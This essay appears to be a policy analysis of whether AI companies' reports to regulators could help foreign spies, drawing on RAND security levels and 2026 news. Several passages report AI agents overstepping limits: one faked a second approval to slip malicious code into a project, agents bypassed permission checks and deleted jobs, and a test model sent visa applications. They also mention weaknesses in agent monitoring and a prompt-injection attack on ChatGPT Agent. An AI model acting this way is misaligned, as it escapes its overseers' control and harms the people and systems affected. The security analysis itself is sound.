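The risk from quantum computers depends on the type of encryption. Agencies usually encrypt stored files with a symmetric method such as AES, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a file. Experts expect quantum computers to weaken strong versions of these methods only modestly. Public-key encryption is more vulnerable. Computers use it to agree on a key when a company uploads its report, and someone who recorded the upload and later broke that step could read everything in it. A portal that encrypts reports so that only the regulator's private key can open them has the same weakness. It should use one of the new methods designed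 to resist quantum computers, perhaps together with an older one so that a thief would have to break both.

If a spy saved a regulator's traffic and could read it in 2036, any training dates in it would be worthless. Home addresses, identity numbers and building plans stay useful for much longer, and an engineer whose details were in the traffic may have a more senior job by then. A regulator that has to assume someone is saving its traffic should be most reluctant to collect these longer-lasting details.

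### Legal confidentiality

Confidentiality laws limit what officials may do with the records they hold. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to apply to AI companies' reports, makes deliberate disclosure a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Exemptions from the US Freedom of Information Act keep a spy from obtaining the records by filing a request, which almost anyone can do, including a foreigner or a front company.

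A third protection applies to "protected critical infrastructure information", a legal status created in 2002 for security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. The government may not release this information to the public, use it in civil lawsuits or use it to regulate the company. A compulsory AI report would not qualify because it is not voluntary. Even if it did qualify, it would be of little use to an AI regulator, which could not use it to regulate the company.

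These laws rely on the threat of punishment, which works only on people a court can reach. US sanctions on a hacker in Shanghai did not recover the Treasury's documents. The OPCW's annex also exempts the organisation from liability when its own staff breach confidentiality, so a plant whose secrets leaked that way could not expect compensation from it.

Legal confidentiality helps a little against theft by limiting how many offices receive a copy. But it can also make the records more useful to a thief, because a company's lawyers may allow a franker report if they believe no competitor will ever see it. A legislature that promises confidentiality should therefore also limit what the regulator collects.

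### A safer version of the 2024 form

Commerce's 2024 proposal shows how many of these protections a regulator could apply while still requiring reports. Most of the purposes in the table come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation. Two are inferences, because the bureau did not separately explain why it wanted to know who held the weights or why a company should keep confirming that nothing had changed.

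| Asked for | Purpose | Safer substitute | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under way or planned for the next six months | To know who is building large models and whether the government should encourage more | Whether a run above the threshold is under way or planned, without dates | Time to arrange tests around a particular run |
| Protections for training and for the weights | To judge which models are secure enough for defence products | An outside assessor's finding against a named security level, and a hash of the plan, which inspectors read at the company | Comparing plans side by side, and independence from the assessor |
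| Owners and holders of the weights | To help prevent theft | The number of holders, and an attestation that all meet the same security level | Noticing that several developers rely on one weak supplier |
| Red-team results | To learn whether enemies could use a model for weapons or cyberattacks | A grade for each danger, with prompts and answers in a reading room | Rare but serious failures that a grade can hide |
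| Safety measures added to the model | To decide how far the defence industry can rely on it | Government tests through an interface the company controls | An understanding of why a safeguard works, and so of how it might fail |
| Large computing clusters | To know who has the hardware to train such models | The region and a range for computing power | Checking a site against satellite images or power records |
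| Other information on safety or national security | To cover dangers the form did not foresee | Specific questions, each with a written reason and a deletion date | Speed when a new danger appears |
| Seven quarterly confirmations that nothing has changed | To check that a company has not resumed large-scale training | One final statement, and a duty to report if it resumes | A regular reminder to a forgetful company |

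Commerce's original procedure, a short notice followed by questions, would suit this form well. Officials could ask most of the questions during a visit, and only about companies that worried them.

A thief who stole this version from the fictional Company A would learn that it planned a large training run, but not that the run would end in June or that the limit on copying the weights would arrive seven weeks later. If the company failed its security assessment, though, the thief could still tell from that finding that it was a good target, so that row belongs on the regulator's offline computer.

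## How well AI companies can withstand state-sponsored intruders

A foreign intelligence service that steals a government's file on an AI company still has to get past the company's defences. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic could deter criminals but might not stop the best state hackers. The ratings behind that report use RAND's 2024 security-level scale, which summarises expert opinion on what it takes to stop different kinds of attacker.

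### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND (2024) listed 38 routes that an attacker could take towards a model's weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in a login product |
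| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less well-protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, or distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Working out secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys |
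| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

RAND found that attackers had already used most of these routes against real organisations. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others, such as a military takeover of the building, are open only to governments.

A company can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. Even if its login system were perfect, a spy could still bribe an administrator.

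RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level to stop each class. A company at any level should also have the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic encryption of the weights |
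| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central control of all copies, approval by several people, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
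| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into one target. SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to withstand the handful they give top priority. The weights of the best American model could well be a top-priority target. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

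RAND estimated that the chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's software ranged from under 20 per cent for an amateur to over 80 per cent for the strongest state.

These estimates are for one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even without reaching them. The 80 per cent is therefore not the chance that China could steal a model from OpenAI. The risk from amateurs as a group is higher than the figure for a single amateur. If ten amateurs each had a 15 per cent chance and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 80 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

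All these figures are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND published a rough average of their views.

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but agreed much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who studies only the public cases would therefore tend to underestimate what states can do.

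### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security. Rosen said they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she considered well below what a company needs against a state like China. She now leads research at IAPS, according to the Taiwanese news report *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* from 聯合新聞網. Her view is informed, though IAPS also argues for a larger government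 role in AI security.

A single number makes the two people's ratings look more precise than they are. RAND offered its measures as guidelines, and no official body certifies which level a company has reached. Neither Daily Sabah nor Gupta identified who made the assessments or how much of the companies' systems the assessors had seen. A company might also have SL4 protection against hackers but only SL2 protection against bribery, and a spy would then choose bribery.

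Anthropic's own account is consistent with the rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review, summarised its appendix on protecting the weights. Anthropic had built its current protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It had not built them to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. (Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale and not on RAND's.)

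A company at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop insider threats. A company that doesn't claim to stop the most sophisticated insiders could therefore fall slightly short of SL3, as the Financial Times reported.

Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so its admission is good evidence about Anthropic. It also said that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems.

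Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding computers at cloud providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. And as companies make distillation and other indirect copying more expensive, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic's reply to the Financial Times, as Gupta reported it, did not contradict the rating. The company said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together.

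OpenAI has said less about how well its defences work. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), it told the Financial Times in November that it protected its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", but that isn't enough to infer a security level.

Neither account of the December ratings mentions Google. In February 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety framework that used RAND's security levels as goals, up to SL4 for a model able to automate AI research. The company did not claim to have reached that level.

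### Why the defences should work even if an intruder has read about them

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. The same reasoning applies to a company's network. An administrator can replace a stolen key in minutes, but redesigning a network can take years. Many people also know the design, including former employees, suppliers, auditors and perhaps regulators, and any of them could lose or sell it.

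At SL3, RAND says a company should assume that an attacker has unexpected access or knowledge, perhaps because he works there or has studied the system for longer than its developers have. RAND wanted several independent layers of defense for the same reason. An intruder who learned from a stolen document how to get past one layer would still face seven more if the company had eight, but only one more if it had two.

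A company whose security doesn't depend on secrecy loses much less when a regulator's copy of its security plan leaks. Keeping the details secret is still worthwhile because it slows intruders down. RAND recommends that companies at Security Level 4 (SL4) treat the details of how they protect their model weights as sensitive.

Anthropic seems to take a similar approach. It published a list of ten controls but removed its caveats about six of them, without saying which six. A note about where Anthropic doesn't use hardware keys, for example, could help a thief much more than knowing only that it uses them.

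Anthropic seems to depend on secrecy in at least one area, the monitoring of its own AI agents. It uses AI to review some of what these agents do, and has admitted that there are simple ways to disable this monitoring, which it described only in the unredacted report. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic has fixed some of them. Until it fixes the rest, a regulator's copy of the unredacted report would be valuable to state-sponsored intruders.

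### Few copies and slow exits

RAND's first priority was for companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A thief can avoid the main copy's protections by stealing a forgotten copy from a researcher's test server. A stolen list of every place that held the weights would be of little use if there were only a few places and all were equally well protected.

Most employees who work with a model don't need access to its weights. At SL3, they use a program that takes questions or instructions, returns results, and makes the weights difficult to copy. An intruder who takes over such an employee's account can misuse the model but can't simply download the weights.

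RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless companies cut the number drastically, to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

A company can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast its servers send data out, because the weights are far larger than the text the servers normally send. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limited the server to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, but the server could still send about 200 answers of 1,000 words each every second.

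But a large company runs its models on many servers. If a thief could take a different piece of the file from each of 1,000 servers, their combined limit would be 10 gigabits per second, and he would again need only 27 minutes. The company would also have to limit the total, without cutting off its customers. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the measure. Some said it was extremely useful and barely disrupted normal work, while others said it was ineffective and very disruptive.

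A thief who knew the limit could stay just below it and copy slowly, so the company also needs people who would notice an unusual transfer within those 18 days. The thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 specialists, warns that thieves could also bypass the main network by sending weights out through the separate networks that technicians use to manage the machines.

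### Logins and second approvals

Hardware keys, like passkeys, defeat most phishing. Knowing that a company uses hardware keys gives an intruder little help, since he still needs the physical key or a computer where the employee has already signed in.

Several of Anthropic's other controls deal with that second possibility. Administrators of its cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, so a stolen login session soon stops working. Its network rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations, and its machines run only approved programs. But if an intruder has taken control of an employee's approved computer inside the company, the intruder's commands may look like the employee's own.

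Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model weights. A spy therefore has to recruit or deceive two employees, and each attempt gives someone another chance to report him. Knowing the rule would help him only in choosing the second person to approach.

Requiring two approvals gives much less protection if one person can control both accounts. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent with live internet access tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It hid the code inside a genuine fix, then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved, ai.rud.is reported. A company can prevent this by tying each approval to a different person's hardware key, but it is harder to prevent an honest but busy colleague from approving changes without checking them.

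AI agents inside the companies are also a problem. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI, so it learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. An intruder who took over an unmonitored agent might do something much less noticeable than deleting jobs.

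### Vetting staff and hiring from intelligence agencies

An insider can learn about a company's defences on the job, without a stolen government file. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. At SL3, a company should have a programme to detect them, and at SL4 it should also test employees' integrity from time to time.

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin, the newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

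In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

Former intelligence officers bring experience that most technology companies lack. RAND recommends that a company aiming for SL4 have people who know from practice how intelligence agencies operate. But former officers generally lose access to new classified reports when they leave, so their knowledge of current threats slowly goes out of date.

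Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the council's stated purpose is to advise on how the United States and its allies can keep a technological lead. The council is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

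Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure its staff. Companies list many possible dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the statement about false applicants is more informative because it describes something that has already happened. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risks.

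Companies have also divided up their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its public meeting rooms apart from its private ones. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works. Dividing an office limits what a visitor or a curious colleague can overhear, but it doesn't stop a spy who works on the targeted team.

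### Controlling suppliers

RAND recommends that a company at SL3 monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioning. Otherwise, a spy who finds the name of the air-conditioning maintenance firm in a government record may target that firm first.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable.

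The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors got no weights or customer data and did not get into Anthropic's main network. So the separation between the suppliers' platform and the weights worked, but Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the misuse for weeks, and it might have gone on much longer without the tip.

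Hardware is harder to check than a contractor's account. A manufacturer or shipper can tamper with cables, cooling units or power systems before they reach the data centre. IAPS considered Chinese-made parts especially risky and wanted governments to find out which ones AI data centres depend on, then move their production elsewhere. At SL5, a company would make its own hardware and software or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. Few companies could do that soon, because they buy chips and electrical equipment from a small number of manufacturers.

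### Isolated networks and slower research

Intruders can't reach an isolated network over the internet, even with a full diagram of it and an administrator's password. They need a person or a device inside the building. That is why RAND made isolation central to SL5.

But a company can't sell access to a model that has no connection to its customers. RAND allowed an exception for models in public use and suggested that engineers develop a sealed device to protect them. Banks already use devices of this kind, which sign or unlock something with an encryption key but never release the key. A version for AI would hold the weights, accept questions and send out only answers.

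Companies could isolate unreleased models more easily than released ones, since no customers depend on them. But isolation would make work harder for the employees trying to improve those models. Under RAND's strictest rules, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair an urgent fault. Rosen said that isolation, tighter control of suppliers and limits on staff access would slow the improvement of models, make a company less competitive and carry a real economic cost, 聯合新聞網 reported.

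No one has published a good estimate of how much these security measures would slow research. If 500 researchers each lost half an hour a day to extra logins and approvals, the company would lose 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 people. It would probably lose more from experiments that never happen because only a few dozen people are allowed to access the weights. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would damage productivity and collaboration.

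Some improvements are less expensive. In May 2024, RAND named seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, simulated attacks by outsiders and programmes to detect insider threats. It said none was yet widespread but companies could achieve all of them within a year. Anthropic's August 2026 controls include some similar measures, such as restrictions on where it stores data and who can access the weights.

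SL4 takes longer because a company has to build some protections into its hardware and perhaps change the layout of its data centres. IAPS pointed out that these changes are easier and cheaper to make before construction than afterwards.

### Government help and compulsory measures

Rosen argued that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the US government. A good briefing might tell a company which software flaw a foreign intelligence service is currently exploiting, so that engineers could look for it. But US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the person briefed may not be allowed to explain the threat to the engineer who has to act on it.

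IAPS suggested that governments declassify some of this intelligence before sharing it. More engineers could then use it, though it might arrive later and with fewer details.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the most dangerous models, along with government-audited data centres. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Federal investigators can check for things an employer can't, such as an applicant's hidden contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The checks would also add to government files detailed personal records like the ones stolen from the Office of Personnel Management.

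Arnold also supported a 2025 bill that would have the National Security Agency write an AI security playbook for defending highly sensitive systems. Agencies could share this guidance with companies without collecting anything from them.

One public example of expert assistance dates from July 2025, when the US testing centre CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent and found the two weaknesses that OpenAI later repaired. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) explained that the testers first thought other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. They then combined the weaknesses with a trick that makes an AI agent follow an outsider's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. The testers needed to understand both ordinary hacking and AI agents to find this attack. However, they were testing a product, so the case provides little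 evidence of how well government experts could help protect weights.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to", according to Gupta.

There is a reasonable economic argument for her view. If a foreign state steals a model, the company loses some of its business, but the public also bears the risk of what the thief does with the model. IAPS argued that companies therefore tend to spend too little on security. Competition makes this worse, since a company that accepts slower research for better security may fall behind one that doesn't. A legal requirement would put American companies on an equal footing, though it would not slow their foreign competitors.

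Lawmakers could not sensibly require RAND's SL5 while no company knows how to achieve it, and RAND did not write its levels as legal rules. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and proposed that governments develop one in stages, starting with the best current practice and later adding protection against the most capable states. A law based on the first stage could require hardware keys, two-person approval and a full list of where each copy of the weights is. An inspector could check all of these at the company without taking the list away.

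## Whether reporting to government raises or lowers the risk

Officials can use a company's reports to help it defend itself, but a spy could also steal the reports and use them to attack the company. Whether reporting makes the company safer depends on how much the officials help, how much the reports would help a spy, and how likely the theft is. A short formula relates these quantities, but nobody has real figures for them yet.

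### The break-even chance of theft

The formula uses four chances, each measured over one year:

- **p0** is the chance of a serious breach at the company if it doesn't report.
- **p0'** is the chance if it does report, the government uses the reports to help defend it, and nobody steals its file.
- **p1** is the chance of a breach once a spy has the file.
- **q** is the chance that a spy steals the file.

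A company that reports faces p0' in a year without a theft and p1 in a year with one. Its average risk is therefore (1 − q)p0' + q p1, and reporting lowers the risk when

(1 − q)p0' + q p1 < p0

If p1 is larger than p0', this is the same as

q < (p0 − p0') / (p1 − p0')

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p0 is 0.20, p0' is 0.18 and p1 is 0.30. Reporting then lowers the company's risk only if q, the yearly chance of theft, is below 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17 per cent. At 5 per cent, reporting would cut the risk from 20 to 18.6 per cent, and at 25 per cent it would raise the risk to 21 per cent.

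Compared with not reporting, reporting lowers the risk by two percentage points in a year without a theft and raises it by ten in a year with one. Five safe years therefore offset one theft, so reporting breaks even if a theft happens in one year out of six.

If the government collects the reports but does nothing to help the company, p0' equals p0 and the limit falls to zero. Any chance of the file being stolen then means that reporting raises the company's risk, provided the file would help a spy. With a 5 per cent chance of theft, the risk would rise from 20 to 20.5 per cent.

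Data minimisation lowers p1, the company's risk if spies steal its file. If the government keeps so little that a theft would leave that risk at 0.20, reporting can never raise the company's risk, however often spies steal the file.

But officials with less information may be less helpful. Suppose a shorter form cuts p1 to 0.21 but halves the government's help, so that p0' is 0.19. The limit for q rises from 0.17 to 0.5, so the shorter form is much less likely to do harm overall. Yet if the yearly chance of theft is only 5 per cent, the company's risk is 19.1 per cent with the shorter form and 18.6 per cent with the full one. The shorter form is better only when the chance of theft is above 10 per cent.

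The formula also assumes that a stolen file is useless after a year. If it stays useful for longer, the formula should use the chance that a spy holds a copy that is still useful. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft, that chance is about 14 per cent for information that stays useful for three years (1 − 0.95³) and 19 per cent for four. In the original example, the extra year would turn reporting from a small gain into a small loss.

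Governments also care about risks other than a breach at the company. MIRI supported reporting mainly so that the government could prepare for rapid advances in AI. A government could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of espionage in return for an earlier warning about a dangerous model.

### Many companies in one file

Suppose that 15 companies report to one agency, that the invented figures above apply to each, and that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a spy steals all their files at once. On average, there would then be 0.09 more breaches a year (15 × 0.05 × 0.12) than if the agency kept the files safe.

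That average doesn't describe any actual year well. In 19 years out of 20, there would be no theft and no extra breaches. In the other, there would be about 1.8 extra breaches (15 × 0.12) on top of the 2.7 that would have happened anyway.

Reporting still lowers the average number of breaches in this example, from 3 a year to 2.79, because the government's help prevents 0.3 a year and reporting adds only 0.09. But a government might prefer a slightly higher average to a rare year in which several leading companies are breached at once. In such a year, the same few specialists would have to investigate every case, and a country could lose much of its technical lead in a few months.

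The figure of 1.8 holds only if the spy service has the staff to attack all 15 companies. A spy service with one good team might use the files only to find the weakest company. The risk to that company would then rise by much more than 12 points, and the risk to the other 14 might hardly rise at all.

### Evidence for the four quantities

Of the four, **q** has the most direct evidence, because intruders have repeatedly stolen sensitive records from governments. These cases show that q is above zero, but they don't give a yearly rate. A new agency's record would take a long time to establish one. If the chance of theft were constant and the agency noticed every theft, it would have to go about 17 years without one before outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that q was below one in six.

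Some evidence exists for **p0**, though it is mostly expert judgement. Two publicly known thefts at leading developers took place at least partly in 2023: the break-in to OpenAI's messaging system and Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files. If there were five such companies, two cases in the four years from 2023 to 2026 would give a very rough rate of 10 per cent a year for each company. Nobody has shown that a state directed either theft, and the count leaves out any breach that a company missed or did not disclose.

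For **p0'**, the evidence is mostly theoretical. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models two firms that choose how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches they detect. A breach at one firm can spread to the other. When a firm reports a breach, an authority passes on advice that makes spreading less likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each firm has a 10 per cent chance of a direct breach and that half of all breaches spread. Each firm's total risk is 14.5 per cent. Now suppose that the firms detect 80 per cent of their breaches, the rate Laube and Böhme assumed, and report all of those. If the authority's advice halves the chance that a reported breach spreads, the overall chance of a breach spreading falls from 50 to 30 per cent, and each firm's total risk falls to 12.7 per cent.

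In Laube and Böhme's model, compulsory reporting lowers total costs when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting costs little, the authority gives good advice, and firms detect most breaches. Breaches probably do spread easily between AI companies, since many use the same software and cloud providers. But the benefit comes from reports of breaches, which officials can turn into warnings for other companies, so the model gives little reason to think that a file of training dates would make anyone safer.

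The model also doesn't include the possibility that someone steals the reports from the authority. Laube and Böhme in effect set q to zero, and still concluded that it may be difficult to set penalties at a level that makes such a law worthwhile. One reason is that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it.

Reporting might even make a company less secure. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a related model in which firms subject to a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though the duty increases welfare under some conditions. Kolt and colleagues raised a similar worry that some developers may run safety tests less rigorously if they must disclose the results. If effects like these pushed p0' above p0, reporting would be a net loss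 even if nobody stole the file.

There is no direct evidence for **p1**, because no publicly known intruder has used a stolen government file to enter an AI company.

### A central file as an attractive target

Critics of the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act have made the fullest version of this argument. The draft required software publishers to tell government agencies about an unpatched flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting it. In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a group of cybersecurity experts objected that this would give dozens of agencies access to a live database of unpatched flaws, which would be a "tempting target for malicious actors".

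The signatories also thought the agencies would not be able to use the information to protect anyone. In the formula's terms, they believed that q was high and that p0' was no lower than p0, which would make reporting a clear loss.

They warned that thieves had already stolen details of flaws from some of the world's best-protected organisations and misused them. They gave no figures, but the theft of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016 fits the description. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that joined the letter, added that governments might use the reported flaws in their own hacking. An AI company that reports to a foreign government could have the same worry, which better protection against outside thieves wouldn't address.

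Software companies have a commercial reason to oppose reporting duties. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition, claimed in *Balancing risk* that compulsory reporting "dramatically increases cyber risk" and that companies should decide case by case how quickly to repair a flaw. The coalition is right that reporting adds risk, since each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw could leak it. But showing that the increase is dramatic would require evidence of how often such leaks happen.

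The EU kept the reporting duty but tried to reduce the danger. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must run and secure a single reporting platform, and rules from December 2025 set out when officials may delay passing a report on. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirmed that the duty took effect on 11 September 2026. The system has operated for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether the critics were right.

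The comparison with AI reporting is imperfect because an AI company can usually fix its own network without waiting for customers, and most reports on AI companies don't describe unfixed flaws. The comparison is closest for urgent incident reports, such as those New York will require within 72 hours.

The signatories suggested starting the 72-hour reporting deadline only once a fix was publicly available. AI regulators could do the same, which would make a stolen report much less useful. But if two AI companies used the same faulty component, officials could not warn one until the other had a fix, and an intruder might already be exploiting the flaw at both.

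The formula treats q, the yearly chance of theft, as fixed, but q probably rises with the amount of useful detail in the file, because a fuller file is more tempting to steal. If adding security plans to a file doubled q from 10 to 20 per cent, q would exceed the 17 per cent limit in the original example, even before counting any increase in p1.

### Whether companies are already the easier way in

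A spy who can break into an AI company directly may not need to steal records about it from a regulator. Daily Sabah reported unverified December 2026 security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic that support this argument. But Brianna Rosen and Anne Neuberger, the two former officials who criticised the companies' defences, concluded that the government should help the companies more or require more of them, and neither argued that a stolen government file would be harmless.

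If the strongest states can already get in, p0 is high for them and a stolen file can't raise it by much. Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of breaching a company, the government's help would cut this to 78 per cent, and a stolen file would raise it to 82 per cent. Reporting would then lower the risk as long as the chance of theft was below 50 per cent.

This argument weakens as companies improve. If a company cut its own risk to 5 per cent, and if the government's help then lowered it to 4 per cent and a stolen file raised it to 10 per cent, the limit for q would be back at about 0.17. A regulator that plans to keep records for ten years should therefore not rely on the companies' current weakness.

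A government's system may also be a more efficient target than a company's, even if it is harder to enter, because one break-in could yield information on every company that reports.

### Public and outdated information

Much of what companies would report is already public. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that leading developers already publish some of the information that the paper wanted governments to receive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the infrastructure behind frontier AI as huge, visible and expensive, and predicts that oversight will focus on only five to ten companies. A spy would therefore learn very little from a stolen list of those companies and their largest buildings.

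Plans also go out of date. MIRI noted that AI developers have trouble predicting everything they will do in the next six months, and that improvements made after training can change a model's capabilities in less time than a large training run takes.

However, old information is also less useful to officials. MIRI wanted companies to file extra reports when their plans changed, which would keep the records current for the regulator and for anyone who stole them. The argument that reports soon go stale is therefore weakest for the reporting systems that keep officials best informed.

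The experts who opposed the EU's draft law would also dispute that a brief report is safe. The draft did not require a full technical description, but they argued that a skilled person who knows only that a flaw exists can work out the details. If they are right, data minimisation would lower p1 by less than its supporters hope, at least for reports about specific weaknesses. A statement that a company's staff use passkeys is far less useful to a thief.

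### Defending and regulating what officials cannot see

Supporters of reporting argue that a government needs information to protect AI companies and to write sensible rules for them. Kolt and colleagues gave the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models. Even ITIF, which opposed how Commerce's 2024 proposal decided who had to report, agreed that the data would help the federal government understand the industry's vulnerabilities.

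Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, considered a scenario in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. They warned that such a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, so the government needs to act before the weights are stolen. To do that, it must know which models are powerful and how well their developers protect them.

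When it announced the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information it would collect vital for ensuring that AI could withstand cyberattacks. But giving officials a company's security plan would have made the company safer only if somebody read the plan, found a weakness and told the company. MIRI told BIS that it would need security experts to assess what it received, and SIIA warned that too much data could make the reports less useful to officials.

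Some government help, such as threat briefings and published security guidance, doesn't depend on reports, so its benefits should count towards p0. Only help that depends on the reports, such as noticing that four companies use the same flawed component, should count towards the difference between p0 and p0'.

Wasil and colleagues proposed ways for officials to learn more about AI companies without collecting a large file. A government agency would regularly interview employees, and resident inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. Spies could still target the inspectors. But an inspector who finds a weakness can discuss it with the company's engineers the same day, so this approach could lower both p0' and p1.

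A report can help a government protect itself. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, for example, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026 and another in May. The department said that it had processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised. Without Anthropic's report, officials might not have known an AI model had sent the applications.

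Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) wrote on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the White House was making such reports compulsory. Its Super Intelligence Force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty. UA.News noted that the published account mentioned no penalty and no way to check whether companies complied.

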